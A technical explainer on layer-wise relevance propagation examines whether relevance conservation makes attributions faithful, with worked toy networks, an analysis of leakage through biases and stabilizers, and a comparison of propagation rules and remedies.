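# Relevance Conservation in Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Whether It Makes Explanations Faithful

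## What conservation and faithfulness mean

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the score that the network gave an input, such as the score for "cat" on a photograph, and passes that score backward, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share, called its *relevance*. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. The shares can be shown as colours in a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers now also use it on language models and, as in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), on models of gene activity.

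The best-known property of LRP is conservation, which means that the shares add up to the score. Papers often cite it as a reason to trust the heatmap. Whether it justifies that trust depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which an attribution (any assignment of numbers to inputs) reflects how the network's output depends on those inputs. Both terms have more than one meaning in the literature, and some of the confusion about LRP comes from switching between those meanings.

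### The backward pass

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron j multiplies the activation aᵢ of every neuron i that feeds it by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products, adds a constant bⱼ (its bias) and applies a nonlinearity. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

zᵢⱼ = aᵢ wᵢⱼ

zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ)

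The last layer outputs one score per class. We write f(x) for the score being explained, usually taken before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

LRP first runs the network forward and stores the activations. It then sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron to f(x) and that of all other output neurons to zero. From there it divides each neuron's relevance Rⱼ among the neurons below, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

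Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Bach and colleagues call Rᵢ←ⱼ a message from j to i. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of its incoming messages, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ. The procedure repeats this step until it reaches the inputs. This formula is the basic propagation rule, and practitioners use many variants of it.

A toy network shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden neurons and no biases. The first hidden neuron has weights 2 and 1, so its value is 2 + 2 = 4. The second has weights −1 and 1, so its value is −1 + 2 = 1. The output is their sum, f(x) = 5. In the backward pass, the hidden neurons receive relevance 4 and 1. Each input contributed half of the first neuron's value, so each receives 2 from it. The inputs contributed −1 and 2 to the second neuron's value, so x₁ receives −1 from it and x₂ receives 2. In total, x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 4.

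The −1 arises because the rule flips the sign of the relevance an input inherits when the input's contribution and the neuron's total have opposite signs. A neuron that ReLU sets to zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so it has no relevance to pass on. The formula is undefined when zⱼ is zero, and Bach and colleagues point out that it needs an adjustment there.

### Local and global conservation

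Suppose that all biases are zero, so that zⱼ is simply the sum of the contributions zᵢⱼ. Then the messages that leave a neuron add up to the relevance that it received, which is *local conservation*:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) / zⱼ = Rⱼ

Summing over a whole layer and swapping the order of the two sums gives

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Σⱼ Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ

So the total relevance is the same in every layer. Since it starts at f(x), the relevances of the inputs also sum to f(x). This is called *global conservation*. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares the principle to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. The paper adds that relevance is conserved in this way when there are no bias terms.

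Global conservation does not imply local conservation. One neuron could lose 2 units of relevance and another gain 2, and the sum over the inputs would still equal the score f(x). *XAI for Transformers* (2022) describes conservation at every layer, component or even neuron as a particularly strong form of conservation. Global conservation alone is easy to satisfy. If f(x) is positive, any list of numbers with a positive total, even random numbers, will satisfy it after each number is multiplied by f(x) divided by that total.

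### Conservation and completeness

Completeness sounds like conservation and is often mistaken for it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a *baseline* x′, a reference input that stands for absent features, such as a black image. An attribution is complete if it sums to f(x) − f(x′). Their method, integrated gradients, multiplies each input's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along the straight line between the two, and it is complete by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that completeness is also called *summation-to-delta* and, in game theory, *efficiency*.

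Conservation requires the shares to sum to the output score, while completeness requires them to sum to the difference between that score and the score of a baseline input. If the output neuron of the toy network is given a bias of 3, the score rises from 5 to 8, and conservation requires shares that sum to 8. An all-zero input now scores 3, so completeness with that baseline still requires a sum of 5.

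Adding 3 to every class score of a classifier leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so its decisions and confidence stay the same. The quantity that LRP has to distribute grows by 3, but f(x) − f(x′), which a complete attribution has to sum to, does not change. However, a complete attribution depends on the baseline x′. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign ½ to each input. From (1, 0), they assign 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) = 1, so both are complete.

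The two totals are equal exactly when f(x′) = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues think that most deep networks have a baseline with a score near zero, which lets one ignore the baseline and read the attributions as shares of the output. Bach and colleagues similarly assume a classifier for which a score of zero means maximal uncertainty, so f(x) is already a distance from neutral. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls LRP an "implicit-baseline" method.

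Two attribution maps can have the same total and still differ. Ancona and colleagues compare a common variant of the basic LRP rule with DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline's activations, whereas LRP propagates the score. They prove that the two methods give the same attributions if the baseline is zero, the network has no additive biases and its nonlinearities map zero to zero.

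LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients preserve the same quantity only where the baseline scores zero. Sarpong and Commey overlook this condition. They list completeness and layer-wise conservation as separate axioms, derive completeness from conservation, and conclude that the three methods differ in how they distribute a quantity, "not in what is preserved".

### Faithfulness and its tests

Faithfulness has no agreed formula. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the definitions in use in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found that, for attributions, nearly all of them are based on changing some inputs and observing how the output changes. Some definitions penalise an attribution for marking unimportant inputs as important, some for missing important ones, and some for both.

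**Leave-one-out scores** are the simplest version. Each score is the drop in output, f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0), when one input is set to zero and the others are unchanged. In the toy network without biases, removing x₁ lowers the output from 5 to 4, a drop of 1, and LRP also assigned 1. Removing x₂ lowers it from 5 to 2, a drop of 3, but LRP assigned 4. The scores differ because without x₂ the second hidden neuron's sum is −1, which ReLU raises to zero.

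Both calculations are correct. The leave-one-out scores sum to 4 rather than 5 because they don't have to sum to the output. They are guaranteed to do so if the function is a sum of separate terms, one per input, each of which is zero when its input is zero. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), removing either input reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each score is 1 and their sum is twice the output. If faithfulness is defined by leave-one-out scores, then attributions can be faithful without conserving relevance.

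The scores have a known weakness when two pixels carry the same information, because removing either one alone may change nothing. Ancona and colleagues show that the results depend heavily on how many features one removes together. When they covered parts of an image with grey squares, the resulting map concentrated on the main subject only for the larger squares.

**Perturbation tests** remove many inputs in sequence, in the order an attribution ranks them. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) established the procedure. The experiment divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the pixels with random values one region at a time, starting with the top-ranked region and stopping after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. It summarized the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the model's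 score over all the steps. A larger area means that the heatmap ranked the regions that matter to the score higher.

The heatmap enters this procedure only through the sorting. Samek and colleagues give the pixel-by-pixel version as a short algorithm, and the relevances appear in it once, inside the command that orders the pixels. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise classifies AOPC as a test of whether an ordering agrees with the model's behavior. So multiplying a whole map by a positive number changes its sum and leaves the result of the test exactly as it was. In the toy network:

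| Attribution | x₁ | x₂ | Sum (output is 5) | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 | 4 | 5 | x₂ |
| LRP, doubled | 2 | 8 | 10 | x₂ |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 3 | 4 | x₂ |
| Leave-one-out, times 5/4 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5 | x₂ |

A perturbation test gives all four rows the same score, though only two of them conserve relevance. Some other measures do depend on the size of the relevance values. Infidelity, which Subhash and colleagues list, treats the attribution as a linear approximation of the network and averages the squared difference between the change in output it predicts and the actual change. Doubling a map will generally change this score.

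The meaning of the drop in score is also in doubt. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an image full of replaced pixels can look like nothing in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Samek and colleagues found a related problem when they compared methods. Integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial drop, but in one example a picture of a dog lost most of its score after 10% of the pixels were replaced, even though it still looked almost intact. They take this to be an adversarial example, an input that fools the network through changes a person barely notices. The top-ranked pixels were the ones the network was most sensitive to, but they left out much of the pattern it was using.

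**Tasks with a known answer** let researchers test explanations without inferring an input's importance from the effect of damaging it. For an ordinary trained network, nobody has the correct explanation to compare with because, according to Samek and colleagues, writing it down would require an expert who understands how the network decides. Researchers therefore build or choose problems where they already know which inputs matter. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion and whose variables interact in a fully known way.

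In such cases we know the answer to the task, but a network may compute the right output in another way. A related but looser test measures how much relevance falls inside a box that a person drew around the object, and it has the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlighted the leaf. The attribution may be wrong, or the network may really have used the leaf.

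### Three claims about conservation

Three different claims hide behind the statement that LRP conserves relevance.

The weakest claim is that conservation is a **bookkeeping identity**. For the basic rule without biases, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer because the fractions zᵢⱼ/zⱼ add up to one. Any other fractions that add up to one would also conserve relevance. The proof needs only a single forward pass, while faithfulness concerns what the network would do if the inputs were different. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) applies LRP to each elementary operation of a network, presents conservation as a guarantee of the construction, and measures faithfulness separately. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* also presents conservation as the principle behind the rules and tests faithfulness separately, by masking highly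 ranked genes.

A stronger claim is that conservation is **necessary** for a valid explanation. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) says that for a method to be valid, "the sum of the contributions from all inputs must equal the model's output", because only then has the method accounted for the whole prediction. This has some merit when people use the scores as amounts. Sundararajan and colleagues, discussing completeness, give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums, where a customer could fairly ask about any part of the price that the explanation leaves out. But they tie the point to uses of that kind and contrast them with a network that only picks the top label. As a general condition, conservation seems too strong, because it would rule out the leave-one-out scores of 1 and 3, each of which is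 exactly how much the output changes when an input is removed.

The strongest claim is that conservation is **sufficient** for faithfulness, so that any attribution that sums to the output shows what the network relies on. Hardly anyone states this explicitly, but it tends to be implied. Otsuki and colleagues write that their formulation guarantees conservation, "thereby preserving the integrity of the generated explanations". *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* argues from conservation that LRP directly decomposes the prediction, and from this that LRP is suitable for auditing which variables a network relies on. Both inferences also require that the relevance was assigned to the right inputs. Otsuki and colleagues also test their maps by inserting and deleting pixels, which would be unnecessary if conservation were sufficient. Because those tests rank pixels by attribution, they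 don't measure whether the map sums to the output.

Bach and colleagues, who devised LRP, define it as "a set of constraints" that different algorithms may satisfy, and they warn that a conserving decomposition is neither unique nor sure to be meaningful. They suggest adding further constraints, for instance that among inputs with positive contributions to an active neuron, a larger contribution should never receive a smaller share of the neuron's positive relevance. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues call a heatmap *consistent* if it conserves the score and contains no negative values. They use consistency as a formal tool for assessing correctness, but concede that a map which spreads the score evenly over all pixels also meets this definition. They think nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap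 should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest. Conservation therefore only narrows the candidate rules, and the case for a particular heatmap rests mostly on the rule that produced it.

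## How biases and stabilizers absorb or add relevance

The proof of conservation assumed that every bias is zero. Most trained networks have biases, and practical versions of LRP usually also add a small constant, called a *stabilizer*, to the rule's denominator. Both change the total relevance as it passes from layer to layer, so the inputs' relevances no longer sum to the score. This difference is called *leakage*, whether the sum is below or above the score.

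Careful statements of conservation include the condition that biases are zero. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) extends LRP to explain the similarity score a network gives two inputs, and proves that the method conserves this score in ReLU networks "with zero biases". It then applies the method to VGG-16, an image classifier that has biases, so the proof does not cover the paper's main application.

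### Leakage at one neuron

When neuron j has a bias, the contributions zᵢⱼ add up to zⱼ − bⱼ instead of zⱼ. The messages of the basic rule then add up to

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ (zⱼ − bⱼ) / zⱼ = Rⱼ (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

The fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the relevance goes to the bias and not to any input. Bach and colleagues describe this share as "absorbed (or injected)" by the bias.

Which of the two happens depends on the signs. Take a neuron with a positive value, as every active ReLU neuron has:

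- A positive bias smaller than zⱼ absorbs relevance. With b = 1 and z = 4, three quarters of the relevance passes on.
- A negative bias injects relevance. With b = −1 and z = 3, the factor is 4/3. The inputs had to contribute 4 to leave 3 after the bias, and the rule credits them with all 4.
- A bias larger than zⱼ reverses the sign. Contributions of −1.5 and 0.5 with a bias of 2 give z = 1 and a factor of −1, so a neuron that receives relevance 1 passes on a total of −1.

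Leakage compounds from layer to layer. If each of 16 layers loses 10% of the relevance it receives, the inputs end up with 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the score. If each layer adds 10%, they end up with about 4.6 times the score. Real layers contain both neurons that lose relevance and neurons that add it, and these changes can cancel, so a total close to the score is weak evidence that little leaked.

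A reader cannot see the leakage in a heatmap either. Bach and colleagues divide all relevances by the largest absolute value before colouring the pixels, so the original total can no longer be recovered.

### What the stabilizer adds

Bach and colleagues introduced the stabilizer because messages can grow without bound when zⱼ is close to zero. They add a constant ε to the denominator if zⱼ is positive or zero and subtract it if zⱼ is negative, which moves the denominator away from zero in both cases. For zⱼ ≥ 0 the messages then add up to

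Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ (zⱼ − bⱼ) / (zⱼ + ε) = Rⱼ (1 − (bⱼ + ε) / (zⱼ + ε))

For negative zⱼ, −ε replaces ε. Practitioners call this version of the rule epsilon-LRP.

Without a bias, the factor is zⱼ / (zⱼ + ε), which lies between 0 and 1, so the stabilizer alone can only absorb relevance. It absorbs nearly all of it if ε is very large. If bⱼ = −ε, the bias and the stabilizer cancel, and the total relevance is unchanged.

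The stabilizer ε also absorbs relevance unevenly. With ε = 1 and no bias, a neuron with z = 10 passes on 91% of its relevance, while a neuron with z = 0.1 passes on 9%. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, note that the stabilizer absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradict each other, and that a large ε tends to keep only the most salient factors. Someone who wants a cleaner heatmap may therefore choose a large ε. The leakage is then deliberate, and removing it would undo the filtering.

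### A worked network

The following network has two inputs, x = (1, 2), and a bias at every neuron:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) = 4

y = h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 1 = 4

With ε = 0, the output neuron has a relevance of 4 but passes 3 to h₁ and 2 to h₂, a total of 5, because its bias of −1 adds 1. Neuron h₁ receives 3 and passes 2 to each input, a total of 4, so its bias adds another 1. Neuron h₂ receives 2 and passes −0.5 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, a total of 1.5, so its bias absorbs 0.5. The relevances of x₁ and x₂ are therefore 1.5 and 4, which sum to 5.5, although the output score is 4.

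With ε = 1, the output neuron's denominator is 5, and it sends 2.4 to h₁ and 1.6 to h₂. These sum to 4, so the top layer conserves relevance, but only because the stabilizer absorbs exactly as much as the bias adds. The same cancellation happens at h₁, which sends 1.2 to each input. At h₂ the bias and the stabilizer both absorb relevance, so h₂ passes on only 1 − (1 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6 of what it receives, in messages of −0.32 and 1.28. The inputs get 0.88 and 2.48, which sum to 3.36.

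The sum is too high at ε = 0 and too low at ε = 1, but it is correct at about ε = 0.617, where the inputs get 1.06 and 2.94. Global conservation then holds even though none of the three neurons conserves relevance. Tuning ε restored the sum, but ε is a numerical constant unrelated to what x₁ or x₂ contributed.

Leave-one-out scores provide an independent check. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 4 to 2.5, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it from 4 to 0, so the scores are 1.5 and 4. These match the relevances LRP assigned with ε = 0, even though those relevances sum to 1.5 more than the output. They match because neither removal pushes a hidden neuron's sum below zero, so the network behaves linearly throughout. In the earlier toy network without biases, LRP conserved the output score but disagreed with the leave-one-out score for x₂.

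### Epsilon-LRP as gradient times input

The agreement arises because, in ReLU networks with ε close to zero, LRP gives the same result as *gradient times input*. This method multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence by induction from the output back to the input.

The claim is that every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, Rⱼ = aⱼ ∂f/∂aⱼ. It holds at the output, where the relevance is f(x) and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it holds for all neurons j in one layer. The basic rule then gives a neuron i in the layer below

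Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) aⱼ ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (aⱼ / zⱼ) ∂f/∂aⱼ

For ReLU, the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, which matches the derivative of ReLU. The sum on the right is therefore ∂f/∂aᵢ by the chain rule, so Rᵢ = aᵢ ∂f/∂aᵢ. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives Rᵢ = xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Biases don't affect this argument, since they only enter through zⱼ. In the worked network, the derivatives of y are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 with respect to x₁ and 1 + 1 = 2 with respect to x₂. Multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 2 gives 1.5 and 4 again.

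The total leakage follows from an identity that Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove for ReLU networks:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ

The second sum runs over all biases in the network. Multiplying all inputs and all biases by the same positive number k shows why the identity holds. Every sum in the first layer is scaled by k, ReLU preserves that factor, and the same happens in each later layer, so the output becomes k f(x). Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives the identity.

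The first sum is what LRP assigns to the inputs. The leakage is therefore the second sum, each bias times its gradient:

f(x) − Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ

In the worked network, the output bias contributes −1 · 1, the bias of h₁ contributes −1 · 1, and the bias of h₂ contributes 1 · 0.5. Their sum is −1.5, and 5.5 − 1.5 = 4. Each term also equals the amount that leaked at its neuron in the backward pass, so the identity gives the leakage at each neuron as well as the total.

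The 5.5 is also the output of the same network without biases. With the weights unchanged and all three biases set to zero, the hidden neurons take the values 4 and 3, and the output is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. Both networks give the inputs the same relevance, but only the network without biases conserves it. The two attributions match whenever removing the biases leaves the same neurons active.

The equivalence also shows when a stabilizer is needed. In a ReLU network under the basic rule, a neuron with a tiny zⱼ has a tiny activation and hence a tiny relevance, so dividing by zⱼ is harmless. Ancona and colleagues note that the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ stays bounded for ReLU and tanh even without a stabilizer. For the sigmoid, the ratio is unbounded near zⱼ = 0 because the function maps 0 to 0.5. For example, a sigmoid neuron with no bias and contributions of 1 and −0.99 has a sum of 0.01 and an activation of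 about 0.5. If its relevance is also 0.5, the rule sends messages of 50 and −49.5.

Those messages add up to exactly 0.5, so local conservation holds exactly even when the shares are a hundred times larger than the relevance being divided. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid units, and they suspect this mechanism is the cause.

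### The bias share in trained networks

One can make the leakage in small examples arbitrarily large or small. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) measured it in real image classifiers by multiplying activations by gradients and summing the products at each layer. Basic LRP is equivalent to this multiplication in a ReLU network, so it would produce the same totals.

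In ResNet-50, a common 50-layer classifier, the relevance totals for a photograph of a gazelle differed greatly from the class score of 18.3, and at many layers they were negative. A heatmap drawn at one of those layers would show net evidence against the class, despite its positive score.

Grabska-Barwińska suggests this is because biases let a network carry a signal with its sign reversed. Consider a hidden neuron that computes 10 − x and an output that computes 10 − h. For x = 1, the hidden neuron is 9 and the output is 1. LRP assigns relevance 1 to the output, −9 to the hidden neuron and 1 to the input. The output bias absorbs 10 and the hidden bias adds 10, so the input's relevance equals the output score. Someone who compared only the output and input totals would conclude that the network conserves relevance.

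In deep ReLU networks, the bias share depends on the input, because a bias affects the output only if its neuron is active, and the input determines which neurons are active. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a model that used only its bias term classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, where guessing among the 100 classes would get about 1%. So the bias share can carry a good deal of information about the image. But a bias isn't attached to any pixel, so dividing its share among pixels requires a further assumption.

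Some biases are easy to overlook, such as those in batch normalization, a layer that standardizes activations during training. After training, the layer subtracts a stored average, which acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret report that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. LRP software has to keep track of them when it merges normalization layers with their neighbours. An August 2023 GitHub issue for the LRP toolbox Zennit, labelled "bug", is titled "Canonizers: BatchNorm loses bias relevance".

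### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have dealt with the bias share in several ways. The table shows the results of each on the worked network with ε = 0, alongside leave-one-out scores for comparison.

| Treatment | x₁ | x₂ | Bias item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bias share unassigned | 1.50 | 4.00 | none | 5.50 |
| Report it as a separate item | 1.50 | 4.00 | −1.50 | 4.00 |
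| Spread it evenly over the inputs | 1.06 | 2.94 | none | 4.00 |
| Drop biases from the denominator | 0.67 | 3.33 | none | 4.00 |
| Set all biases to zero (output becomes 5.5) | 1.50 | 4.00 | none | 5.50 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1.50 | 4.00 | none | 5.50 |

A common choice is to leave the biases' and stabilizers' share of the relevance unassigned. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes relevance as conserved except for what the bias receives and the stabilizer absorbs. According to the manual page for the R package innsight, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)* (R Documentation), the decomposition is generally approximate for this reason. Readers therefore can't treat the relevances as parts of a known total. But the missing amount is easy to find by subtraction, and reporting it makes the approach transparent.

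**Reporting the bias share as a separate item** makes the total exact without changing the inputs' relevance. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues treat each bias as the weight of an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. That neuron receives relevance like any other and keeps it, since nothing feeds into it. The only new information in the total is the size of the bias share, which describes how much the network depends on its biases and doesn't affect the comparison between x₁ and x₂.

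Srinivas and Fleuret give every bias a separate score, partly because they prove that no single map of input scores can satisfy two properties they consider basic. One of their examples shows that scores can add up exactly to the output and still miss an input's effect. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 at x = 2, where the ReLU is inactive. Their method assigns the whole 1 to the outer bias and nothing to x, although setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

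For convolutional networks, whose biases act at particular positions in the image, FullGrad also turns the bias terms into maps and adds them to the input map. It did better than competing methods in the FullGrad paper's perturbation tests. However, it takes absolute values and rescales each map, so the final heatmap no longer adds up to the score. Grabska-Barwińska got better maps by replacing the bias terms with activations times gradients from hidden layers. In the VGG-16 example, the bias map of the last convolutional layer was strongest around the edges of the image, away from the gazelle.

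**Spreading the share evenly** puts the missing relevance back on the inputs. Bach and colleagues mention that one can redistribute the residual in this way. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, write it as a rule with a switch δ, where N is the number of neurons that feed neuron j:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = [zᵢⱼ + (ε · sign(zⱼ) + δ bⱼ) / N] / [zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)] · Rⱼ

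The rule always redistributes the stabilizer's share of the relevance to the inputs. When δ = 1, it also redistributes the bias's share, so the numerators sum to the denominator and relevance is conserved. When δ = 0, the bias absorbs its share.

Arras and colleagues compared the two settings on a network that classifies sentences from film reviews by sentiment. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 test sentences, in order of relevance, and tracked the network's accuracy. The leaking version did slightly better than the conserving one, and they recommend it. As in other perturbation tests, a correct total could not in itself have improved the score, but the result suggests that returning the bias share made the ranking no better, and perhaps a little worse.

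Spreading the absorbed relevance evenly across the inputs of a single fully connected layer adds the same amount to each input, so their ranking cannot change. In a network with several layers, the ranking can change because even spreading alters the relevance of hidden neurons, which then pass on different amounts.

Spreading the bias evenly also gives relevance to inputs that do nothing. For example, the function f(x) = 2x₁ + 3 ignores its second input, x₂. At x₁ = 1 the score is 5, of which x₁ receives 3.5 and x₂ receives 1.5. Adding more unused inputs would lower the share of x₁ further. The relevances still sum to 5 in each case, but a user would wrongly conclude that x₂ mattered.

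**Dropping biases from the denominator** means dividing each neuron's relevance by zⱼ − bⱼ, the sum of its inputs' contributions, so that the fractions add up to one. At a single neuron, this multiplies all messages by the same factor and leaves the inputs' relative shares unchanged. Across several neurons, it changes the neurons' relative weight, which is why the table shows 0.67 and 3.33 where the basic rule gives 1.5 and 4.

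This remedy fails badly when a neuron is active mainly because of its bias. In the earlier case with contributions of −1.5 and 0.5 and a bias of 2, the denominator becomes −1, so a relevance of 1 turns into messages of 1.5 and −0.5. Both signs are wrong, since the input that pushed the neuron down gets positive relevance and the one that pushed it up gets negative relevance. The basic rule would have sent −1.5 and 0.5, which have the right signs but sum to −1 instead of 1. The remedy is also undefined when the contributions cancel exactly, because the denominator is then zero.

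Shreyas911, in *[BUG] Relevances not conserved in A1B0, W2, Bounded*, found that three rules in the LRP toolbox iNNvestigate did not conserve relevance. The user worked through one of them, A1B0, which counts only positive contributions. For a layer with two inputs, the toolbox adds the positive part of the bias to the denominator once, but the user argued that conservation requires adding it twice. About a month after the report was filed, ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / albermax/innvestigate issues and pull requests* listed it as open and awaiting triage.

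The toolbox appears to follow the formula published by Bach and colleagues, who also count the bias once and accept that it absorbs relevance. The user's version conserves the total only if each input's numerator also contains a full copy of the bias. Ancona and colleagues' printed epsilon rule has a related ambiguity. It places the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would literally count it once per input, but their proof counts it only once.

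Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1, the bias is 2, and the neuron has relevance 6. The options compare as follows:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias once in the denominator | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| A copy of the bias for each input | 3.75 | 2.25 | 6 |
| Bias spread evenly | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6 |
| Bias dropped from the denominator | 4.50 | 1.50 | 6 |

The user reports that the manual version conserves relevance "up to machine precision". Each of the last three rows would too, but they assign different amounts of relevance to the first input, so a conservation check can detect that the toolbox fails to conserve relevance but can't help in choosing among the repairs.

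**Training without biases** removes the cause. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) study networks in which multiplying the input by a non-negative number multiplies the output by the same number. A ReLU network without biases has this property. They prove that gradient times input then equals integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, so one backward pass replaces the 20 to 300 gradient calculations that integrated gradients usually needs. By the equivalence above, epsilon-LRP with ε close to zero gives the same attribution.

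The methods still differ in the worked network. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives attributions of 1 and 3.5, because h₁ is inactive for the first quarter of the path from the baseline to the input. These sum to 4.5, the difference between the input's score of 4 and the baseline's score of −0.5.

A bias-free network is the only case here where the relevance sum reflects a property of the function itself. An all-zero input scores zero for every class, so conservation is equivalent to completeness with that baseline. But the predicted class cannot depend on the overall scale of the input, because doubling every pixel value doubles every class score. Retraining an existing model without biases also doesn't explain the original, because it produces a different model.

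Removing biases seems to reduce accuracy only slightly if training accounts for their absence. Hesse and colleagues call the loss "surprisingly minor" in two application domains. Grabska-Barwińska surveyed more than 20 image classifiers and found that simply deleting the biases ruined most of the modern ones, all of which used batch normalization. When the biases instead shrank gradually to zero and the network could adjust, VGG-16 recovered its full performance and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of its own.

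A network without explicit biases can still learn implicit ones. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) describes image classifiers with all explicit biases fixed at zero so that their explanations account for the full output. The models learned to use dependable features of the input, such as image edges, as implicit biases. Relevance on those edges correctly reflects the network's computation, but a viewer could easily mistake it for evidence about the object.

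Grabska-Barwińska also tested whether exact sums lead to better explanations. In the ResNet-50 without biases, every layer's total equalled the new score of 20.2, as the theory requires. The signed maps became more accurate, with fewer large regions of reversed sign. The unsigned maps, which show only how important each region is, improved little, and the best maps obtainable from the network did not improve at all. In VGG-16, removing the biases had little effect on the maps. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that "completeness is not essential for interpretability", where completeness means summing to the score. Two architectures are a narrow basis for such a general claim, and the improvement in the signed maps is some evidence against it. However, that improvement is hard to attribute to the exact sums, because retraining without biases also changed how the network represents the image.

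## What each propagation rule conserves

The leakage formulas so far apply to the basic rule and its epsilon version. Other rules divide a neuron's relevance in different proportions, usually to produce cleaner heatmaps, and most of them also preserve the total relevance when there are no biases. The table below restates the common rules for linear and ReLU layers listed by Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, where u⁺ = max(0, u), u⁻ = min(0, u), and n is the number of inputs.

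| Rule | Share of Rⱼ that input i receives | Sum of shares, no bias | Sum of shares with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 1 | 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ |
| Epsilon (for zⱼ ≥ 0) | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) | zⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) | (zⱼ − bⱼ) / (zⱼ + ε) |
| Gamma | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / gⱼ | 1 | 1 − (bⱼ + γbⱼ⁺) / gⱼ |
| Alpha-beta | α zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ | α − β = 1 | 1 − α bⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β bⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ |
| Positive-only | zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ | 1 | 1 − bⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ |
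| Squared-weight | wᵢⱼ² / Σₖ wₖⱼ² | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 1/n | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded-input | qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ | 1 | 1 |

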